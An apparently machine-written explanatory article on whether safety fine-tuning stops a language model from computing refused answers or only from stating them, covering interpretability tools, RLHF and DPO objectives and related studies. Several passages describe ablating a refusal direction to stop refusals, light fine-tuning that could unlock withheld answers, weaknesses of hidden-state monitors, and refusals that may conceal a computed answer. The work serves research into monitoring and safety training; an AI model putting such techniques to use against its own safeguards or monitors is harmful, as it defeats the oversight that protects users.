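# Does safety training stop a language model from computing an answer, or only from giving it?

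## How a chat model produces an answer and how its insides are studied

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next word in a text. It builds a reply by predicting one word after another. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them further so that they decline some requests and soften their answers to others. Safety fine-tuning is any training after the first, general stage that has this effect.

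When a chat model refuses a question, it may never have worked out an answer, or it may have worked one out and then overridden it before producing the output. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network while it processes the question to tell which happened. This takes some knowledge of how the network is built and of the few tools that can read or change those numbers.

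### From a question to the next word

A chat model given the unfinished sentence "Beats Music is owned by" should continue it with "Apple". The model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat assistants. It first splits the text into units called tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching non-experts the methods for studying a model's insides. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers.

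Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If h stands for the vector at one token position, a layer does the following:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that this additive form lets researchers break the computation down into the contributions of separate parts.

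Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the key at each available position, and converts the scores into weights:

weights = softmax(q·k / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head then takes the sum of the values, weighted by these numbers, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from that position's vector. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent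 Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of triggers that switch a model's output language, therefore treats the last position as the natural site for any computation that depends on the full input.

The other half of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

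MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix U converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J), and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(U·h)

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with answers such as "Apple". For each of GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly and blocked the last position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other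 words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. So information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

By the time of that second transfer, the vector at the last token of the subject already holds many associations. When the researchers converted such vectors into vocabulary scores, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Avenger, Tony and Stark. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top fifty tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The early MLPs supplied most of these associations. In about 70% of predictions, Geva and colleagues saw attention heads in higher layers then extract the attribute that fitted the relation. The roles of attention and MLPs differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Alibaba's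 Qwen, attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do.

No position can draw on later ones, so the vector at "Music" is the same whether the sentence goes on to ask about the owner or the year of founding. The network gathers associations there before it has processed the rest of the request. In a study of refusals, finding a fact at the subject's position therefore does not show that the network has worked out the answer to the question that follows.

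Each run of the network produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they produce those steps in the same way. This procedure doesn't require the network to have worked out the later sentences of a reply when it produces the first word. The claim that a model had already computed its answer is therefore fairly clear when the answer is a single word, such as "Apple", but much less clear when it is a page of instructions.

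### From text predictor to chat assistant

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers feed the network a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers in its matrices) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with more questions of the same type, about Germany and then Italy, whereas a fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

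Supervised fine-tuning, the usual next step, keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example conversations, each with a reply that someone wrote or selected beforehand. A chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens, marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. If the examples include harmful requests followed by polite refusals, the model learns to produce refusals the same way it learns to produce any other kind of reply.

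Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on replies it has generated. People first compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies. The chat model then generates replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a fixed text, whereas RLHF scores the reply as a whole and also provides negative feedback, making some kinds of reply less likely.

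Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same goal as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and directly adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

Most released chat models are trained with more than one method. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the early pattern in 2022, went through supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, then the training of a reward model, then RLHF on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and a final round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with answers that a program can check. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, and their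 makers do not publish the full details. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied thirteen chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They list the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimization. This mixture complicates research on refusals, because a result about "safety-trained models" may rest on several kinds of training, and a result about one kind may not hold for another.

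A refusal is a reply that declines to give what the user asked for. The network generates it token by token, like any other text. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains one of a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because matching phrases cannot show whether the rest of the reply is coherent or harmful, they also use a second model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to label each reply safe or unsafe. Models refuse for different reasons. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used questions that models decline either because the answer could be harmful or because it is uncertain, and there is no reason to assume that the same process produces both kinds of refusal. Some products also filter the model's output with a separate classifier, which is outside the dispute about what happens inside the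 model.

### Reading what the network represents

Barez and colleagues distinguish evidence that a researcher can recover a piece of information from a network's hidden states, the vectors at its intermediate layers, from evidence that the network's output depends on that information. The logit lens, the linear probe and the sparse autoencoder provide the first kind of evidence, because they don't change the computation.

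The logit lens answers the question: if the network had to stop at this layer, which next token would it favour? It dates from a blog post of 2020, and it applies the final conversion step to the vector hₗ from an earlier layer l:

pₗ = softmax(U·hₗ)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the full version, which also applies the rescaling that normally precedes the unembedding. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows how the prediction develops. Early layers often give scattered or irrelevant tokens, and later ones converge on the output. The method assumes that intermediate layers store information in the same format as the last layer, which is only roughly true.

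A linear probe answers a different question: can a simple formula recover this particular fact from the hidden state? The researcher collects hidden states for many inputs, attaches the correct label or number to each, and fits

ŷ = w·h + b

where w is a learned list of weights, b a constant, and ŷ the probe's estimate. For a yes-or-no property, a further function converts the estimate into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that played no part in the fitting. Shrivastava and Holtzman explain the preference for such a plain formula: a more powerful probe could learn to work out the answer for itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Even an accurate linear probe may pick up a property that merely tends to accompany the one of interest, or information that later layers never use.

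A probe requires the researcher to decide in advance which property to look for. The logit lens needs no such choice, but it can express what a vector holds only as single tokens from the vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders avoid both limits and answer the question: which recurring features, out of a large learned dictionary, are active here? The method rests on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have entries, by giving each concept a direction in the space of possible vectors and letting the directions overlap. A small auxiliary network learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few of these directions:

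z = σ(W·h + b), with h ≈ D·z

The columns of D are the directions, and z records how strongly each one is active. Training penalizes reconstruction errors, and it also penalizes total activity in z so that most entries stay at zero. Researchers or other language models then examine the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "legal language". These labels are interpretations, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role in the network.

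### Testing what the network uses

To find out whether the output depends on a piece of information, an experimenter has to intervene by changing something inside the network, letting the rest of the computation run as usual, and comparing the new output with the original.

Activation patching answers the question: does this part of the network, at this point, carry the information that makes the difference between two prompts? It takes three runs. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the first run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the second processes "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, except that the experimenter replaces the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run. The effect is

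effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the score for "Rome". If the network now answers "Paris", the transplanted vector was enough to produce that answer in its new context. If nothing changes, the relevant information sat elsewhere.

In an example from the same paper, the logit lens correctly showed that a vector held information about Paris, but its top-ranked token was a poor guide to what later layers would extract from that vector. For the vector at "Tower" in layer 20, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When the experimenters moved that vector into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

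Steering and ablation change a hidden state along a chosen direction v. Researchers often find v by averaging the hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Steering adds the direction:

h′ = h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and the question is whether more of this ingredient produces more of the behaviour. Ablation removes the direction, and the question is whether the behaviour survives without it. For a vector v of length one, the formula is

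h′ = h − (h·v)v

The term h·v measures how far h extends along v. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with a = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Ablation leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. A refusal direction is one that stops refusals when removed and causes them when added. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions.

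Researchers often combine the two kinds of tool. A probe's weights w or a feature from a sparse autoencoder also define a direction, so a researcher can read a property and then steer or ablate along the same direction to test whether the property affects the model's output. These methods assume that the network represents the concept as a straight line in vector space, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

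A positive result from such experiments is stronger evidence than a negative one. If adding or removing a direction reliably changes the behaviour, the direction has a causal influence on it, although the intervention may also disturb other features or work through a route the network does not normally take. If removing the direction changes nothing, the network may still use the information, because it can hold the same information in other directions or reach the same output by another route.

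## What the two views claim and what each predicts

Researchers often say that a model "still knows" the answer to a question it refuses. The phrase covers several situations, and an experiment that demonstrates one of them may not show whether the others hold. Stating either view precisely therefore requires distinguishing these situations first.

### Four states of an answer

Suppose developers train a chat model to decline all questions about who owns a company, and a user asks who owns Beats Music. The answer, "Apple", is *stored* if someone can recover it from the model's weights, for example by asking in a different way. It is *computed* if the network's hidden states represent it while the network processes this question. It is *selected* if the network carries it forward as the reply, so that the vector at the last position favours "Apple" as the next token. It is *spoken* if the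 model writes it out.

A refusal shows only that the model did not give the answer. "The model still knows it" can mean that the answer was stored, computed or selected, each a stronger claim than the one before. Most of what a network learned in pretraining plays no part in any given reply, so a model that refuses may well not have used an answer it has stored in its computation.

Evidence that a model stores an answer does not show that it computed the answer when it refused, though the two are often confused. If a user rewords a request until the model complies, the weights evidently contain the answer, but the reworded request is a different input and leads to a different computation. The same limit applies to some probe results. Shrivastava and Holtzman recovered refused information from hidden states, but they took those states while the model was processing a neutral sentence that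 only named a country, an occupation or a person, not the refused question.

"Stored" also needs a limit, because enough further training can teach a model something it never contained. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure for whole tasks, such as solving school mathematics problems. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

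C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, with access to θ, is at least δ }

The information that the model contains about the task is the complexity without the model minus the complexity with it:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs and used their lengths as upper bounds on the shortest length. A 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a language model to perform strongly on some of their tasks. By the same reasoning, a model stores a withheld answer to the extent that recovering it takes less information than supplying it from outside. If the recovery procedure trains the model on examples that already contain the answer, its success doesn't show whether the weights held the answer before.

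### The two views and the possibility between them

The upstream view is that safety fine-tuning stops the model from computing the unwanted answer. The weights may still store the answer, but no hidden state represents it while the model processes a question it will refuse. The output-stage view is that the fine-tuned model computes and selects the answer much as the base model would, and the last layers then override it.

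An intermediate possibility is that the network computes the answer and represents it in its hidden states, but fails to select it for the reply, so the last layers have nothing to override. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested versions of all three possibilities on multiple-choice questions that a model answered wrongly after the user stated a harmful purpose. Their evidence favoured the intermediate one.

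A network can represent an answer and fail to use it even without being trained to refuse. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked base models and their post-trained versions to judge whether negated statements about cities and countries were true. In the base models, linear probes at the last position of the prompt separated true from false statements perfectly. Yet the answers of one base model, OLMo 2, hardly reflected this information, and those of another, Apertus, tended to be reversed. Supervised fine-tuning corrected both. To locate the correction, Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. At layer 16, about halfway through the network, copying the states at the few tokens after the statement was enough to correct the answers.

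The fine-tuning here covered general conversation and was not specifically about safety, but the result still bears on refusals. It confirms that a model can compute an answer without selecting it, even when a probe can find that answer at the position from which the model produces its reply. It also shows that a change in how a network reads out what it represents can occur in the middle layers. Finding that training changed the "readout" is therefore not enough to show that it acted at the output stage.

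*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studies political censorship in nine open-weight models. It describes alignment as a sequence in which the model detects a concept, routes it and generates the output. Routing turns a detected kind of request into a policy such as answering, refusing or deflecting. The probes in this study detected the sensitivity of the topic. A network can register that a question concerns a forbidden event without working out what happened at that event, so the sequence fits all three possibilities until someone finds the answer itself in the hidden states.

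### Two meanings of "upstream"

A language model computes from lower layers to higher ones within a single pass, and from earlier tokens to later ones over the course of a reply. "Upstream" can therefore mean in a lower layer or at an earlier token.

When researchers say that a model decides to refuse early or late, they usually mean in its early or late layers. *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the refusal direction back to features in early layers. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential of these was a feature for sexual content. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) likewise found that in Qwen3-8B, an attention head in layer 17 helps start a refusal, which heads in later layers then strengthen. The layer-17 head supplies less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output, so a researcher who measured only direct contributions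 would place the decision too late.

An early refusal signal does not by itself support the upstream view, because many attention heads and MLPs work in parallel and a representation of the answer can develop alongside the signal. After locating the signal, researchers still have to run another experiment to look for the answer.

In the token sense, the first word of a reply comes before everything after it, so a refusal that happens late in the layers can still come early in the tokens. Suppose a user asks for a page of instructions, and the network favours "Sure" as the first word until the last few layers replace it with "Sorry". This is an override at the output stage in terms of layers, but it comes before all of the instructions, and the network never works them out because each later word continues the apology.

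The network could not have worked out the whole page beforehand in any case. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small classifiers on hidden states from the prompt, before the model had produced any tokens. The classifiers predicted, better than chance, the approximate length of the reply, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, and the option the model would choose at the end of an explanation. These are general attributes that many different texts share.

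When an answer depends on several steps, even a one-word answer may not appear in a model's hidden states until late. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They tried to predict the final answer from the hidden states while the model wrote out its count. Their accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%.

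The output-stage view fits one-word answers best. When the answer would be a page of instructions, the view can only mean that, before refusing, the network had selected the opening of a compliant reply or represented some of the key facts. Evidence of either would not show that it had computed the full answer.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A safety-trained model is asked a question with two options, A and B, and withholds the correct answer, A, by choosing B. A researcher takes two readings at each of five depths of the network. One is a probe's estimate at the tokens of the answer options. The other is the logit-lens score for A minus the score for B at the last position. Positive numbers favour the correct answer.

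| Possibility | Reading | 20% depth | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream view | Probe at the options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upstream view | Lens at the last position | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Intermediate possibility | Probe at the options | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Intermediate possibility | Lens at the last position | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Output-stage view | Probe at the options | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
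| Output-stage view | Lens at the last position | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −3 |

With only two options, a lens score of s corresponds to a probability for A of

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In the output-stage case, the probability of the correct answer is 98% four-fifths of the way through the network. The remaining layers then lower the score by 7, and the probability falls to 5%. In the upstream and intermediate cases, the probability never rises above 50%, and a slight general preference for B brings it to 27% at the end. These two cases look the same under the logit lens at the last position and can be distinguished only by the reading at the answer options.

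If nothing about the correct answer reaches the output, and the correct option is equally often A and B, the model should be right about half the time over many such questions. If late layers regularly reversed a correct choice, accuracy would fall far below half, and a network can't be reliably wrong without using information about what is right. Laubrock makes this point with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a judge's bias from the judge's ability to tell two things apart. A bias toward one answer shifts all judgments in the same direction, so it can't reverse their order.

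### What each possibility predicts

The predictions below are for a case where a chat model refuses a question that has a one-word answer. "Patching" here means copying the information about the answer from a run in which the model gives the answer.

| Method | Upstream view | Intermediate possibility | Output-stage view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the last position | Never favours the answer | Never favours the answer, though a probe can find it somewhere | Favours the answer in the middle or later layers, then drops it |
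| Patching in early layers, at the question's tokens | Restores the answer | Changes little, since the answer is already represented | Changes little |
| Patching in later layers, at the last position | Restores the answer | Restores the answer | Changes little, since the last layers still override it |
| Steering against the refusal | Works only from before the layers that would compute the answer | Works from before the step that would carry the answer forward | Still works shortly before the output |
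| Comparison with the base model | Hidden states differ from the point where the base model computes the answer | Both models represent the answer, but only the base model carries it forward | Hidden states are similar until the last layers |
| Retraining | Quick if the weights still store the answer, slow if they do not | Quick | Quick, and changes to the last layers are enough |

Real experiments are harder to interpret because a patch normally replaces a whole vector, which may hold both the answer and the signal to refuse. If the model then gives the answer, the patch may have supplied the missing answer or removed the refusal signal. Researchers can partly separate these effects by patching single attention heads or directions.

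Steering has a similar weakness. If a model complies after an experimenter removes the refusal direction throughout the network, this shows that the answer was stored, but the model may have computed it only because of the intervention. The depth at which steering stops working and the quality of the resulting answers are more informative. When Frank removed the direction for political sensitivity in four models, three gave accurate answers and one named the wrong historical events. An upstream block could produce such errors, but Frank attributes them to an overlap between that model's factual knowledge and its censorship mechanism, which would cause the intervention to damage both.

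The logit lens can also mislead because a word it reveals need not influence the reply. One example, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, concerns the question of what colour grass is. Several features inside the model looked much alike through the logit lens, all favouring words related to "green", but they had different effects on the model's behaviour. If the lens shows the withheld answer in a middle layer, researchers still have to intervene on the model to establish that the answer was on its way to becoming the reply.

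Retraining is the least useful test for telling the three possibilities apart. All three allow the weights to store the answer, so a quick recovery is compatible with each.

### Where the dispute came from

Much of the argument goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which was not mainly about safety. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, using only supervised fine-tuning. People judged its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

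Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples contained a harmful request with a full or partial refusal. The trained model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Thirteen examples are unlikely to have taught it what counts as harmful, so it more plausibly learned those distinctions in pretraining and learned from the examples to reply to harmful requests in a new way.

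Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100, while reasoning kept improving. A Llama 3 model solved 14.7% of a set of mathematics problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the LIMA dataset, and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the lack of definitions for "knowledge" and "capabilities". *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) instead distinguishes training that makes accessible behaviour more likely from training that extends what a model can do. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do either.

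In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at where in the network safety training acts. They took the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained only its unembedding matrix, which comes after the last layer, to imitate the output of Llama 2 chat. Meta had trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. On a set of harmful requests, this lowered the base model's harmfulness score from 3.84 to 1.00, the same as the chat model's. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 4% to 14%, compared with 23% for the chat model.

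The experiment shows that a change confined to the output can produce safe replies. It doesn't show whether ordinary safety fine-tuning works that way, because Chen and colleagues prevented the rest of the network from changing. The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't settle this either, because it concerns when a model acquires the knowledge it stores. A model could have learned everything in pretraining and still refuse a question without computing the answer.

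Of several later studies, *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the output-stage view. It concludes that harmful information is present in early layers and that safeguards act in later ones. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that instruction tuning suppresses only the direct expression of refused information. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that DPO left a small model's ability to produce toxic text in place and "bypassed" it. The bypass works by activating the relevant parts of the network less, so this result is better evidence that the content is stored than that the model computes it and then overrides it.

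Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, concludes that chat training left the partisan structure in Llama 3.1 8B intact but cut its causal connection to the output, which resembles the intermediate possibility. Tam compared the base model with the chat version, which Meta had trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO but without reinforcement learning. The comparison used a direction at layer 18 of 32, found with a probe, that distinguishes the language of Republican politicians from that of Democratic politicians. On 84 prompts, many of them political, hidden states spread over a range of 1.75 along this direction in the base model and only 0.40 in the chat model. Five features with recognizable political content were sometimes active in the base model but never in the chat model.

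These measurements also fit the upstream view. If the political features are already inactive at layer 18, the chat model may not represent partisan content for these prompts at all. The comparison is also uncertain because Tam derived the direction from the chat model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores along that direction may not measure partisanship.

None of these authors concludes that safety training generally stops a model from computing unwanted answers. The upstream view rests on particular findings, such as the inactive features in Tam's study and the reduced activation in Lee and colleagues' study. Whether it holds may depend on the model, the type of question and the training method.

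### What depends on the answer

Which view is right affects how well developers can supervise a model by monitoring its hidden states. If the model computes the answers it withholds, a monitor could in principle read them and compare them with what the model writes. Otherwise, a monitor can at most recognize the kind of request, which is useful but not enough to predict what the model will do. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip some of their layers to save time, a probe at layer 16 distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, 62 of 200 harmful prompts were already marked as dangerous at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

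Monitors also need stricter tests than high accuracy on the prompts used to build them. Frank's probes identified politically sensitive prompts with 100% accuracy, but probes did equally well when trained to tell food from technology, or even to reproduce randomly assigned labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of numbers per hidden state, a linear probe can fit any division into two groups. The probes for political sensitivity did remain well above chance on categories of prompt held out from the fitting. Counting refusals is not an adequate substitute for examining a model's internal states. Frank found that across three generations of one model family, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero while slanted answers reached their highest level.

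The durability of safety training also depends on which of the three possibilities is correct. All three allow the weights to store the answer, so none guarantees that a refusal will survive further training, but they differ in how much that training would have to change. Laubrock fine-tuned a model on 2,000 news texts, each correctly labelled as written by a human or by AI. Before this training, the model's answers did not distinguish the two kinds of text, although probes could read the difference in its hidden states. Afterwards, it answered almost perfectly on new texts of the same kind, with little change in what the probes could read. If a model computes a dangerous answer but fails to select it, a similarly small amount of training might make it give that answer.

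Whether a refusal is honest depends partly on its wording. A model that replies "I won't help with that" is openly withholding information, whatever its hidden states contain. "I don't know" is a claim about the model itself, and it is misleading if the network has computed and selected the answer. It is harder to judge if the answer is only stored, since the network may not have produced anything on this occasion that the reply could hide. The clearest candidates for concealment are cases where a model gives a wrong answer while representing the right one, but even there a probe reading shows only a mismatch between representation and reply. Several of the base models in Laubrock's study misjudged negated statements in this way without any training to withhold the truth.

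## What safety training asks for and what it changes in the weights

Every common method of safety fine-tuning scores a model's text, and none includes a term for what the hidden states contain. A model could therefore satisfy the same training objective by never computing the unwanted answer, by computing it without selecting it, or by overriding it at the end. The objective specifies only what a perfectly trained model would output, so researchers have compared weights and hidden states before and after training to find out how real models produce their outputs.

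### A reweighted distribution of replies

RLHF trades reward against distance from an earlier version of the model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x, let π_ref be the reference model (a frozen copy from before this stage), and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score. In the form given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, training looks for the model that maximizes

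average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over the training prompts and the model's own replies to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of replies has moved from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all replies y

It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the price of departing from the reference. Without this penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring reply every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. With it, the optimum is

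π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model keeps the reference model's distribution of replies but multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the reward.

In the following invented example, the reference is a base model that usually answers a harmful question, and β is 0.5.

| Reply | Probability before | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Probability after |
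|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.60 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 1% |
| Partial answer | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 29% |
| Refusal | 0.10 | +1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 70% |

The products add up to 1.050, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column. The harmful answer is now rare, but its probability is not zero.

The training target is a filtered version of the original model's distribution of replies but, as Korbak and colleagues explain, it doesn't follow that the trained network contains a filter. They treat the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so the optimum is the updated belief, and they separate the choice of this target from the method of approximating it. One method is a literal filter, which discards the original model's replies until it writes an acceptable one. With this method, the model computes and writes out any harmful answer before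 the filter discards it. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the weights until the model's own distribution comes close to the target, and a network could do that without ever computing the harmful answer.

The objective does not require the model to lose information about the withheld answer, but it provides almost no incentive to keep it. Suppose the harmful answer in the example has an accurate version, with a probability of 0.45 before training, and an inaccurate one, with a probability of 0.15. If the reward model scores both at −2, both probabilities shrink by the same factor at the exact optimum, and the accurate version remains three times as likely. A model at that optimum would therefore still need information about which harmful answer is right. But if the model reversed the ratio and left everything else alone, its score on the objective would fall by only about 0.003, whereas training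 as a whole raises the score by 1.12.

Real training also differs from this description. The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which may already refuse most harmful requests, in which case the penalty helps preserve those refusals. Developers also don't train until the model reaches the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference.

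### The same target from pairs of replies

DPO reaches the same optimum without a reward model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = S(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Rafailov and colleagues then solve the formula for the optimum for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

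The last term is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a loss that contains only probabilities of text. For a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, it is

loss = −log S( β log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

In the example above, the refusal is the preferred reply and the harmful answer is the rejected one. Before training, both ratios equal one, the expression in the outer brackets is zero, and the loss is 0.69. At the optimum, the refusal is about 7 times as likely as before and the harmful answer about 57 times less likely. The expression then equals 3, which is the difference between the two rewards, and the loss is 0.05. The updates shrink during training because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, a pair's influence on the weights is proportional to S of the same expression with its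 sign reversed. Here that value falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

### From the loss to the layers

Because these objectives concern only the output, one might expect training to act mainly near the output. The calculation of the weight changes gives no reason for this. Consider two candidates for the next token, a and b, and let u_a and u_b be their rows in the unembedding matrix. For a final hidden state h, the definition of softmax gives

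log P(a) − log P(b) = (u_a − u_b) · h

The most direct way to favour a over b is therefore to move h along the fixed direction u_a − u_b. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering methods, accordingly approximates the effect of DPO as the addition of one vector to the hidden state:

h after DPO ≈ h before DPO + α · d

This requires the competing tokens to be roughly the same across prompts. For whole replies, the underlying identity is exact only at the first position where the preferred and rejected replies differ.

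The formula describes the required change in the final hidden state, but any layer can bring it about, since each one adds to the same running vector. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, works through the case of supervised fine-tuning on refusals. If the first token of the refusal is s, the loss at that position is −log P(s), and its gradient with respect to the final hidden state is

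g = Σ P(k) · u_k − u_s, summed over all tokens k

Training moves the hidden state against this gradient, which means towards u_s and away from the tokens that the model currently favours. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients, then works down through the network. If g_l is the gradient at the output of layer l, the gradient at its input is

g_(l−1) = g_l + J_lᵀ g_l

where J_l describes how the layer's contribution responds to small changes in its input. The first term passes the gradient down unchanged, and the second accounts for what the layer itself would do with a shifted input. Weights in every layer thus receive an update that makes the refusal more likely.

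Measurements of trained models confirm that the changes are spread out. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven algorithms, including DPO. Training changed only 5–30% of the parameters, but these lay in nearly every matrix of the network. The change to almost every matrix was also close to full rank, so it was not confined to a few directions.

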